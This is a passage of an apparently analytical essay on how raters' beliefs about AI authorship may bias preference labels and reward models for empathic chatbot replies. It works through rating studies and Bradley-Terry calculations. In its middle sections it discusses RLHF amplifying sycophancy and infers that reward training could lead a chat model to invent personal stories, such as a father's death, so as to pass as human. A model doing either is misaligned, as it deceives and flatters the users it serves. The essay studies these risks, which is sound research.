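Such cases can't explain the overall pattern, because it also appears in Stanford Human Preferences. People wrote the comments in that dataset and voters assumed that people had written them, so a dislike of machines that imitate people could not have affected the votes. The pattern also appears in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgements, so it must have a more general cause.

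One likely reason raters seem to prefer less human-sounding text is that it contains more information. Texts that score low on human-likeness tend to be longer and more analytical and to contain more numbers, while those that score high contain more pronouns and warmer language. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a rater who picked correct answers would seem to prefer a less human tone.

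People's knowledge that they are talking to a machine could still add to the effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest this for PRISM, which includes many conversations about politics, religion and other contested subjects. They think people may dislike hearing a language model state its own opinions. But the size of the gap did not vary significantly with participants' age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

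The clearest sign that authorship matters comes from a follow-up experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, then had people recruited online compare its replies with the original model's for 500 prompts. The less human version won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, not a significant difference. But some comments show that people were thinking about the author. One person objected to the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things", and another disliked AI that pretends to care.

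These people would presumably accept "I'm sorry" from a friend, so they were not objecting to the words themselves. Others preferred the original model because it seemed friendly and personable. Knowing that a model wrote the text can therefore put off some raters and not others, and a result of 40% against 36% would not show how many raters were in each group.

None of these datasets was built for emotional support, where people may want more warmth. The closest evidence is from Chatbot Arena conversations about life advice. Replies about life advice sounded more human overall than replies about technology, but users seeking life advice still preferred the replies that sounded less human.

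### Why do models avoid personal stories?

Beliefs about authorship should matter most when a reply tells a personal story. For example, the person who found a dead father's glasses in a coat pocket might get the reply, "I came across my dad's watch last year and had to sit down." This might be comforting from a stranger on a forum, but from a chatbot it is a lie. Raters who know they are judging a chatbot should reject it, and a model trained on their choices should learn not to write such things.

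In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), none of the language models' replies to people seeking support mentioned a personal experience, compared with 17.2% of replies by freelancers with a background in psychology. The replies were to 101 Reddit posts, with 303 written by three models and 290 by 27 freelancers. In a second study, the researchers took the top-voted comment of at least 100 words on each of 1,000 posts, and 68.2% of these comments mentioned a personal experience.

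The Reddit figure does not show whether voters reward personal stories when they believe a person is telling them, because Gueorguieva and colleagues did not compare these popular comments with less popular ones. Personal stories may be just as common among comments that hardly anyone voted for.

The gap between the two human groups is also larger than the gap between the freelancers and the models. Reddit users choose which posts to answer, and many presumably answer because they have been through something similar. The freelancers had to answer the posts they received. They also wrote as a close friend of the poster, which may have made it harder to draw on their real lives. The setting alone seems to create a difference of about 50 percentage points between the two human groups.

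Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the models to write as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words, while the freelancers had no word limit. The limit left the models less room for stories. The role is a less convincing explanation for a lack of stories, since peer supporters often draw on their own experience.

Developers' own rules are probably the strongest alternative explanation for why models avoid personal stories. A company can decide that its model should never claim to have had a childhood or a divorce, and write example answers that follow this rule. The model would then learn to avoid personal stories before any rater compared two replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues also suggest a design choice, because people may find it strange or deceptive for a model to report personal experiences.

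Two other features of the replies fit poorly with the idea that raters removed whatever a machine can't truthfully say. Models often open with a phrase like "I'm really sorry to hear that", the sort of claim that annoyed some raters in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. If knowing that a machine wrote the replies had led raters to remove personal stories, it should have made these phrases rarer too. Models also seldom asked questions (GPT-4 Turbo in 5.9% of replies and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%), although a machine can ask a question without saying anything untrue about itself. Something other than raters' knowledge of authorship must explain the lack of questions, and it might explain some of the missing stories as well.

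Raters who didn't know who wrote the replies found the models' more empathic than the freelancers', even though the models avoided personal stories. In the first study, 500 people rated the replies, and the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the freelancers.

Counting personal stories in the same model's output before and after preference training would help explain why they disappeared. If they were gone before preference training, raters' choices could not be the cause. If they disappeared during it, beliefs about authorship would be a more plausible explanation, though raters might have found the stories irrelevant.

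### What audits of preference data have found

Audits have shown that preference data are noisy, but none has measured the effect of beliefs about authorship. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same annotator had given to very similar exchanges in PRISM, and found a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%.

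One participant in the PRISM dataset saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges very different scores. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 57% of the cases, usually because the exchange gave them nothing to have a preference about. In another 32%, the person seemed to form a different opinion on the spot each time.

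A smaller test found similar problems with choices between two replies. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat their judgements without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that each person leaned towards one response in every pair and chose it with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice would be

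p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8. On this simple model, a typical rater would choose the response they favour four times out of five. That leaves room for a belief about the author to change some choices, though it doesn't show that any such belief did.

The researchers found that people were especially inconsistent when they called a response only "slightly better", so they tested their models only on pairs where one response was "much better". Filtering the data like this may also reduce the influence of beliefs about authorship, because a small bias is most likely to change a close decision. But many empathy comparisons are close, so developers who drop them lose much of what raters can tell them about empathy.

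Consistency checks can't detect a bias that a rater applies every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about raters who always interpret "helpful" in their own way. It also applies to a rater who always gives lower scores to expressions of sympathy because a machine wrote them, and who may even look unusually reliable as a result.

Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's demographics, politics or personality, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring. They did not test whether leaving out these raters improves a reward model.

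Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for another hidden influence, the rater's state of mind. They suspect that stressed or distressed raters favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. The paper has no data. It proposes comparing three training stages of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. Even if the emotional style of the replies changes between stages, the comparison would not show that raters' stress was the cause. Part of the preference data for Tülu 3 came from GPT-4o, not from human raters who could have been stressed.

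Their calculations apply to beliefs about authorship too. Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, whether because they are in an unusual state or because of a belief about who wrote it. If the choice would otherwise be even, 53% of all labels will favour that reply, and a Bradley-Terry model would score it about 0.12 higher than the alternative.

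Hiring more raters would not remove this shift. Raters who work for the same contractor read the same instructions and may come to share assumptions, so they tend to err in the same direction. More labels would only give a more precise estimate of the biased average.

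## When does a belief about authorship reach the reward model, and when does it cancel out?

A rater's belief about authorship cancels out when it applies to both replies and counts against them equally. It reaches the reward model when the rater thinks the replies have different authors, or when the belief counts more against one reply because of what that reply says.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why once it includes the belief. Let q_A be how much a rater would like reply A if they thought a person had written it. Let b_A be 1 if the rater believes an AI wrote it, 0 if they believe a person did, and something in between if they are unsure. If believing in an AI author costs a reply c points, then

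P(A over B) = σ((q_A − q_B) − c(b_A − b_B))

The reward model is trained on the two texts and the choice, but not on b. Siththaranjan and colleagues would call b hidden context, so the model can fit b's effects on the choice only through the text.

The rating experiments only roughly support the assumption that the penalty c is constant. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the AI label lowered ratings of human and AI replies by about the same amount, but in the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, it lowered ratings of human texts by about twice as much as ratings of AI texts.

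### When both replies seem to come from an AI

In a same-source pair, b_A and b_B are equal, so the penalty cancels out. The two replies to the grieving user scored 1.2 and 0.4. A penalty of 0.5 would lower them to 0.7 and −0.1, but the gap would still be 0.8, so 69 raters in 100 would still choose reply A.

The penalty cancels out whatever its size, even if it differs between raters, because each rater subtracts the same amount from both replies. Most preference datasets consist mainly of pairs of AI replies, so a general dislike of AI writing should change few of their labels.

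The belief could still matter if it made raters care less about differences in empathy between replies. Suppose raters who think "it's only a machine" give those differences half their usual weight. The gap of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and 60% choose reply A instead of 69%. The reward model would still rank the replies correctly, but empathy would count for less when it competed with another quality, such as brevity. Researchers do not appear to have tested this.

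### When one reply seems human and the other does not

When a pair contains one AI reply and one human reply, the whole penalty for believed AI authorship remains. If the AI reply is rated 0.54 standard deviations higher when raters don't know who wrote either one, and believing an AI wrote it lowers its rating by 0.27, its advantage falls by half. Both figures are plausible given the rating experiments, and the penalty of 0.27 is the effect Reis and colleagues found for medical advice.

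As in the earlier calculation for two equally good replies, suppose that opinions follow bell curves with the same spread and a rater's noise is independent between the two replies. An advantage of d standard deviations then gives the AI reply a share of Φ(d / √2).

| What raters believe about the authors | AI reply's advantage (d) | Share who choose it | Bradley-Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
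| Both replies have the same kind of author | 0.54 | 65% | 0.61 |
| The truth | 0.27 | 58% | 0.31 |
| The reverse of the truth | 0.81 | 72% | 0.93 |

Knowing who wrote each reply halves the AI reply's advantage but does not reverse the preference. The exact shares depend on the noise in the two ratings being independent. If a rater who is harsh on one reply tends to be harsh on the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the shares in the first two rows become 71% and 61%, and the penalty lowers the share by ten percentage points instead of seven.

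Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a tilt enters a reward model. They study sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users who are wrong, by comparing replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them. They show that only pairs with one reply of each kind can change the average score of one group relative to the other. The same reasoning applies to human-written and AI-written replies. If raters know who wrote each reply and the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices exactly, the average score of the AI group falls by c. In this ideal case, adding more pairs of AI replies would not reduce the penalty, because those pairs contain no information about how AI replies compare with human ones.

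A real reward model can apply the penalty only through features of the text that tend to differ between human and AI writing. Such features exist. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that a reward model scored chat models' text higher than human text, and used the difference to detect AI writing. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) builds a similar detector by comparing a chat model with the base model it came from. Chat models learn to write text that scores well, so their high scores don't show whether a penalty for AI authorship lowered them.

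Although a chat model can't change who wrote its replies, it can change their style. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, people sometimes mentioned a personal experience when supporting someone, but models never did. If raters dislike AI authorship, a reward model trained on their choices in mixed pairs might therefore give higher scores to personal stories. Training a chat model on those scores could teach it to invent such stories, for example about a father's death, and so pass as human. This is an inference from the formula, since no published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on choices between texts with different author labels.

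### When the penalty depends on what the reply says

Raters may accept "You weren't ready to find those glasses" from a chatbot but object to "My heart broke when I read about the glasses." Let s measure how strongly a reply claims to share someone's feelings, from 0 to 1. If the penalty falls only on such claims and the rater believes that an AI wrote both replies, then

P(A over B) = σ((q_A − q_B) − c(s_A − s_B))

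If a rater believes the same thing about who wrote both replies but penalizes one more than the other, the penalty doesn't cancel when the replies are compared. The ratings that Rubin and colleagues collected fit this pattern, since the AI label affected ratings of sharing and caring but hardly affected ratings of understanding.

Suppose that raters would split evenly between the two sentences about the glasses if people had written both, and that the whole penalty of 0.27 standard deviations applies only to "My heart broke." Under the same assumptions about noise as before, 42% of raters would choose that sentence, and a Bradley-Terry model would score it 0.31 below the other. Nobody has measured this penalty in choices between two AI replies, and the figure of 0.27 comes from ratings of medical advice.

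The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues measured a case with the same structure. Participants applied one belief about the car to both clips, but it counted more against the faster clip because a poor driver is more dangerous at speed. The researchers' formula for such choices assumes that raters judge each clip partly by what their imagined driver would do next.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should take an agent's abilities into account, and that the harm comes from false beliefs about them. In a simulation, they trained an agent to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. An agent that never slipped earned an average of 7.92 points when the simulated rater knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 when the rater expected it to slip.

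A rater who rejects "My heart broke" because a chatbot wrote it may be giving the developer useful information, since most users will also know that they are talking to a chatbot. The preference label would mislead a developer who wanted to know how the sentence would sound from a friend.

### When raters guess the author from the style

Raters who see no author label can still guess who wrote a reply. Someone who reads "I'm really sorry to hear that" may decide that a machine wrote it and like it less for that reason. Then b depends on the text, and so does the reply's overall appeal, q − cb. A rater who has nothing against AI but finds the phrase stale could make the same choices.

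Suppose raters choose the reply without the phrase 60% of the time when the two replies are otherwise equally good. The score gap is then about 0.4. Dislike of the phrase might account for the whole gap, or it might account for 0.1 and a penalty for AI authorship for the other 0.3. Both explanations predict the same choices in every pair, so more preference labels would not help decide between them.

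*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that observed behaviour does not uniquely determine both what an agent wants and how it turns its wants into actions. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because a simple explanation can be badly wrong about what the agent wants. Researchers have to add an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. People run into the same difficulty when they watch others. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports that people who were shown a few moves by an agent that might have false beliefs or poor self-control gave several different explanations for the same moves.

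The reward model's scores would be the same under either explanation of the 60%, but the consequences for users would differ. If raters find the phrase stale, removing it improves the reply for everyone. If they only treat it as a sign of AI, removing it helps readers who don't know who wrote the reply, but does little for ChatGPT users, who already know an AI wrote it.

Raters who guess who wrote a reply can also penalise the wrong one, because people often guess wrong, as workers did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. If raters take stock phrases as a sign of AI, they would mark down a person who writes that way, and the reward model would learn to score those phrases lower whoever wrote them.

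### When developers pool data from raters with different beliefs

Developers often combine preference labels from several projects, whose raters may know different amounts about who wrote the replies. In the example with the 0.54 advantage, 65% of raters chose the AI reply when they thought both replies had the same kind of author, and 58% did when they knew the truth. If half the labels come from each group, the combined share is about 61% and the fitted score gap is 0.46, which matches neither group's preferences.

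Beliefs about authorship can cause a larger problem when raters score replies than when they choose between them, because developers sometimes collect a separate score for each reply and turn the scores into pairs later. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4's scores, keeping only pairs that differed by more than one point. Suppose that human raters had given the scores instead, and that only one group knew the replies came from an AI. A reply worth 4.2 points might get 3.9 from the informed group and lose to a reply that the other group scored at its true value of 4.0. The pair would then contain the full penalty, as a mixed pair would, even though no rater compared the two replies or thought they had different authors.

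Keeping only large rating differences would help, but it would not remove the bias. If knowing that an AI wrote a reply lowers its rating by 0.3 points and the threshold is 1 point, a reply whose raters did not know needs a real advantage of only 0.7 points to enter the data as a winner, while a reply whose raters knew needs 1.3. The dataset would therefore contain too many wins for replies whose raters did not know.

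Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still ranks replies by their average appeal if the hidden context only adds well-behaved random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every reply. A belief that counts against some replies more than others does not meet this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average appeal from anonymous choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this impossibility result to raters whose choices are noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

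Raters' choices reveal much more about how many of them object to something than about how strongly they object. Suppose a chatbot's claim to share raters' feelings makes a reply 0.2 points better for 70% of them and 3 points worse for the other 30%. About 39.9% of choices would favour the reply with the claim. If the claim made the reply 6 points worse for the second group, that figure would fall only to 38.6%.

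The ranking can also depend on which other replies are in the dataset. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of raters disagree about which of two responses is better. The trained model ranks one of them higher when a third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but ranks the other higher when that share is 4%, even though no rater's opinion has changed and the data are unlimited. Adding a few human replies to a dataset could therefore, in principle, change how a model ranks two AI replies.

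Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling labels from raters with different instructions. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, some raters were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 with both together. The two sets of instructions often conflict, so pooling informed and uninformed raters would probably have a smaller effect. The drop in explained variation shows only that the model's input lacks some information, and a developer would still have to identify it.

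### How training can enlarge a small tilt

Reward models can rely on a feature more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to produce two versions of each of 100 answers, differing mainly in that feature, and had three people judge each pair. Reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward models' choices (0.36).

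The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the people in the new test on jargon more than half the time.

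Some of this enlargement comes from how the test works. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18, but when two versions are otherwise identical, even that gap makes the one with jargon win every comparison. The test also used different people from those who labelled the training data, and their tastes may have differed. The 39.4% is therefore good evidence that reward models depart from people's judgements, but it doesn't measure how much training enlarged a bias in the labels.

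Zhang and colleagues removed every example that contained a list from the training data, and the resulting reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the base data, that share rose to 77.5%. In the same experiment with bold text, it rose from 57.5% to 88%.

The few added pairs could have such a large effect partly because no other examples contradicted them. A few mixed pairs in a dataset of AI replies might have a similar effect, since the other pairs contain little information about human writing. But the added pairs all showed the same preference, whereas a penalty of 0.27 changes only about seven choices in a hundred.

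A bias in preference labels can also spread beyond the task that produced it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations so that they more often favoured gender stereotypes (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026). Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the chat model, which then also recommended films in a more stereotyped way. A penalty that raters apply to AI-sounding sympathy might similarly affect replies unrelated to grief, though nobody has tested this.

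The next step, training the chat model, can enlarge the tilt further. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reply's score is r, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when replies that contain it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than replies that don't. When β is small, this means that they have a higher average score.

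Suppose a chat model claims to share the user's feelings in half its replies, and the hypothetical penalty on "My heart broke" makes these replies score 0.31 lower than otherwise equal ones. With β at 1, the proportion of such replies falls to 42%, the same as the proportion of raters who chose the sentence. With β at 5 it falls to 18%, and with β at 10 to about 5%. Zhang and colleagues used a setting equivalent to 10 when they trained chat models on their biased data, although real training doesn't reach the formula's ideal result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same formula for biases that come from raters' stress.

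Shapira and colleagues proved their theorem for unlimited data and perfect training, so they also tested it on real reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they had a chat model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts.

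The proof applies to any behaviour that can be identified from the text of a reply, including claims to share feelings and phrases that sound like AI. Researchers have not yet measured whether raters give such replies lower scores because they believe an AI wrote them.

The proof also shows that the change in a behaviour depends on how often the chat model already shows it. If the model almost never does something, training has few examples to reward. A model that never tells personal stories would be slow to start inventing them, even if the reward model scored them higher. The use of stock expressions of sympathy, which models include often but not always, could rise or fall much faster.

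## Do training, pay and written guidelines weaken the effect?

Training, pay and written guidelines probably don't stop raters' beliefs about who wrote a text from affecting their ratings, and some versions could strengthen the effect. Most experiments on author labels test ordinary readers, but companies that build chat models pay their raters, give them rules and sometimes look for people with clinical experience. Nobody appears to have varied these conditions and measured the effect under each, so the evidence comes from comparing studies of different people.

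A general dislike of AI cancels out when raters compare two AI replies, as they usually do. Training, pay and guidelines therefore matter mainly when raters compare an AI reply with a human one, or when they penalize some AI replies more than others.

### Judging support meant for someone else

Unlike a wine drinker, who judges their own drink, a rater judges comfort meant for someone else. This should weaken the effect, and in the rating experiments the penalty was about half as large among third parties as among recipients.

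The effect can still change many choices. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five good and five bad. For each account, participants read one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, rated how compassionate each was, and chose the one that better addressed the experience. This is the closest match to a preference label for empathy when one reply is by a person and the other by a model.

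In one study, the human replies came from five people the researchers had picked as the most compassionate of ten writers. In the next study, they came from trained volunteers at crisis lines in Toronto. The raters in both studies were members of the public recruited online, and about half knew who had written each reply.

| Who wrote the human replies | Chose the AI's reply, authors hidden | Chose the AI's reply, authors named | AI's lead in compassion (5-point scale), authors hidden | AI's lead in compassion, authors named |
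|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | 68% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Labelling the replies by author reduced the AI's share of choices by 11 or 12 percentage points and its lead in compassion by more than half, though most choices still favoured the AI. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the replies' scores would shrink by about 0.47 in the first study and 0.56 in the second. The penalty of 0.27 standard deviations in the earlier example would shrink it by only 0.30. The effect may be larger here because people saw both author labels side by side. In consumer studies, the penalty is also larger when the same people judge both an AI and a human.

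In another study, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told all 58 participants whether each reply came from an AI or a crisis volunteer. The AI's lead over the volunteers was larger for caring (d = 1.02) than for understanding (d = 0.51). This need not contradict Rubin and colleagues' finding that an AI label mostly lowers ratings of sharing and caring, because the questions here asked whether a reply expressed concern or offered support, which a reader can check in the text, and not whether the writer truly cared. The study also had no group without author labels, so the AI's lead in caring might have been even larger if participants hadn't known who wrote the replies.

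### Clinical training and other expertise

Clinicians know more about good support than most people, but the few studies of them don't show that they pay more attention to the words and less to the author.

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology, who had each done three to six months of internships. The students rated excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three written by a customised version of ChatGPT. When they didn't know who had written the excerpts, they rated the AI's higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the students gave higher ratings to the AI text that they believed was human. Finally, the researchers revealed the true sources, and the students rated the real therapists' excerpts higher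 on all three measures.

The most informative result is that the ranking reversed with true labels, which did not happen among the untrained raters in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The swapped round is less informative because the AI's text had both the human label and the higher blind ratings, so it would probably have been rated higher anyway. But the students went through the rounds in a fixed order and had just learned that the researchers had misled them, so many could probably guess what the study was about. There were also only six excerpts, and Dolan gives no effect sizes. The experiment suggests that some clinical training does not protect raters from the effect, but not that training makes it worse.

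An earlier study involving the same two researchers found a different pattern in a mixed group, many of whom had no background in psychology. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) had 140 people rate advice on everyday problems for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. The participants believed that all of it came from human counsellors. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same advice knowing which replies ChatGPT had written. Ratings of the human replies rose by 0.42 to 0.57 standard deviations, while ratings of ChatGPT's replies hardly changed.

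This looks like a bonus for humans rather than a penalty for AI. However, everyone rated the advice blind first, so something else could have changed over the six months. If people had become more generous in general, that could have raised their ratings of the human replies, while a penalty for AI cancelled the same rise for ChatGPT.

The most experienced raters were the 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, whom Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, recruited in Sweden. They read questions from a newspaper's mental-health column, each with the published expert's answer and one by GPT-4. They rated each answer without knowing the author, then guessed who had written it. Their guesses were right 45% of the time, no better than chance. These are their average ratings, grouped by what they guessed:

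| Rating (1 to 5) | Guessed that AI wrote it | Guessed that an expert wrote it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | 2.42 | 4.12 | 1.70 |
| Motivational empathy | 2.83 | 4.13 | 1.30 |
| Cognitive empathy | 2.91 | 4.19 | 1.28 |
| Scientific quality | 2.93 | 3.75 | 0.82 |

A gap of 1.70 is more than five times the drop of about 0.3 points that Ruben and colleagues found when they assigned the author labels themselves. Much of the gap probably arose because clinicians decided that a cold answer must have come from a machine, rather than because that belief lowered their ratings. The order of the gaps fits this too, because people expect emotional warmth least from an AI. The true author can't explain the gap, since the clinicians guessed no better than chance and rated GPT-4's answers higher for emotional and motivational empathy.

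Members of the public show the same association. In research by Hatch and colleagues (described in Healio, 2025), panelists were barely better than chance at telling therapists' replies from ChatGPT's, and responded more positively to replies they believed a therapist had written.

Expertise may help raters recognise AI when they have more text to read. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* had skilled and unskilled raters read transcripts of therapy sessions without knowing whether the therapist was human. Only the skilled raters could reliably detect the AI, and they disliked it. The AI therapists spoke more words in fewer turns and echoed the client more closely, which a skilled rater might reasonably consider poor therapy. But once a rater recognises the AI, any penalty for AI authorship can also apply, even without an author label.

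Research on wine also suggests that expertise can either weaken or strengthen a label's effect. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2008) found in more than 6,000 blind tastings that people without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less on average, while trained tasters showed signs of liking them more. Trained tasters seem to notice more differences between wines, so a label should influence them less. But training also gives people stronger expectations. In *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), 54 wine students described the smell of a white wine dyed red mostly with words they used for red wine.

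Experts agree more about empathy than crowdworkers do. In *When LLMs Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models judged 200 conversations about personal problems. Agreement among the experts was high, though it varied with how clear and subjective each criterion was. The models were nearly as reliable as the experts and more reliable than the crowdworkers.

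Training can make raters more reliable without making them less biased, and a fixed bias then changes more of their choices. Suppose two replies are equally good, but bias gives one a penalty of 0.27 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions as before, 58% of raters choose the other reply. If training halves the random variation in raters' opinions but leaves the penalty unchanged, the penalty equals 0.54 of the new, smaller standard deviations, and 65% choose the other reply. Training would also have to halve the penalty to keep the share at 58%.

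### Guidelines can make the penalty official

A rater may reject "My heart broke when I read about the glasses" because it sounds false from a chatbot, or because the guidelines require raters to reject such claims. The preference label is the same in both cases, so guidelines can replace a rater's own penalty for these claims with a required one.

DeepMind's written rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, said that it should not claim to have a body, feelings or a human identity. Raters judged separately whether a reply broke a rule and which reply they preferred, and DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. This kept the penalty for breaking a rule apart from raters' other preferences, but raters could still count the same claims against a reply when choosing which one they preferred.

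OpenAI's first published rules for its models, a 2024 draft that survives in a translated copy as *LLM Specification*, were partly meant to guide the people who produce preference data. A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibits "confident claims about its own subjective experience or consciousness (or lack thereof)". A model therefore breaks the rule if it flatly denies having emotions, just as it does if it claims to be conscious. Sparrow's 2022 rules would have allowed the denial. A rater applying them to "My heart broke" and "I'm an AI and feel nothing, but I can listen" would have had an official reason to reject only the first reply, whereas the 2025 rule would have given the rater a reason to reject both.

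Raters still need a lot of judgment to apply the rule. One of OpenAI's examples of a good reply begins "I'd love to help with that!", so ordinary politeness doesn't seem to count as a claim about feelings. "I'm so sorry" presumably doesn't either. But "My heart broke" could be a figure of speech or a claim to have suffered, and raters may decide based on what they believe about machines.

Anthropic's rules raise a similar difficulty. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the rule "Never deceive the human into thinking they're talking with a person". An invented story about finding a late father's watch would clearly risk breaking this rule. A claim to feel sad is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is uncertain whether its model Claude has well-being, and wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude's interests matter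 morally. A rater who shares this uncertainty can't treat the claim as a lie.

A penalty set by written guidelines can be much larger than one that comes from raters' private reactions. With the hypothetical private penalty in the earlier example, 42% of raters chose "My heart broke" over an equally good sentence, a score gap of 0.31. If a rule instead forbade the sentence and raters followed it 95% of the time, they would choose it only 5% of the time, and the gap would be about 2.9. The reward model would learn to penalize such claims far more strongly, even if no rater personally minded them.

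A penalty written into the guidelines is not a bias if the developer wants it. The developer can also explain that penalty and change it later, which it can't do with a belief that raters never mention. But if a company changes its guidelines and keeps using older preference labels, its reward model learns from raters who were following different rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes one change to guidelines, an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

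No experiment seems to have tested whether written rules reduce raters' private penalties. The closest evidence is from Raj and colleagues, who asked readers to judge the objective quality of creative writing and found that this did not reduce the penalty. A company's guidelines are longer and come with feedback, so they may work better than a one-line survey instruction.

### What the pay rewards

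Whether payment makes raters more careful depends on what they are paid for. Raters paid for their time have no particular reason to ignore the author. Ovsyannikova and colleagues paid everyone a fixed £4.50 in the two studies that compared hidden and named authors, and naming the author still shifted participants' choices. Paying per comparison also rewards speed, which could encourage raters to use the author's name as a shortcut, as Haverals and Martin's participants may have done.

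Paying raters for accuracy requires a correct answer. A company can mix in test questions with known answers and pay raters more for getting them right. This should reduce the effect of knowing who wrote the text when the question is about a date. But the "correct" answer to a question about empathy is the opinion of whoever wrote the test. If that person dislikes sympathy from chatbots, the bonus rewards raters for rejecting it too. In consumer research, real stakes did not reliably shrink the AI penalty, though those experiments rarely paid people for accuracy.

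Paying raters for agreeing with each other is the riskiest scheme for judgements of empathy. It can work well when the question has a factual answer. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that crowdworkers analysed content more accurately when a bonus gave them a reason to think about how their peers would answer. Careful workers tend to agree on the right answer, so a worker who wants to match them has to look for it.

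When a question has no factual answer, raters who are paid to agree may find it easiest to agree on a common prejudice. Suppose again that 42% of raters choose "My heart broke" and 58% choose the equally good alternative. A rater who earns a bonus for matching another rater will get it 58% of the time by choosing the alternative, compared with 42% for "My heart broke". A rater who cares only about the bonus and correctly guesses which option most people prefer will always choose the alternative.

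If half the raters do this and the rest answer honestly, the share who choose "My heart broke" falls to 21%. The score gap grows from 0.31 to about 1.3, although nobody's opinion has changed. The chance that two raters agree also rises, from 51% to 67%, so the company's quality checks would show an improvement.

Checks based on agreement would also miss the shared effects of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. Shared errors make a dataset less informative than its size suggests, too. If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

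n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about nine.

A company may create this pressure even without an explicit bonus. If it drops raters who often disagree with the majority, raters who want to keep the job have the same reason to guess what others will choose.

### Familiarity with AI, and feeling threatened by it

Professional chatbot raters see far more AI writing than most consumers do. This should weaken their reaction to it, but probably only slightly.

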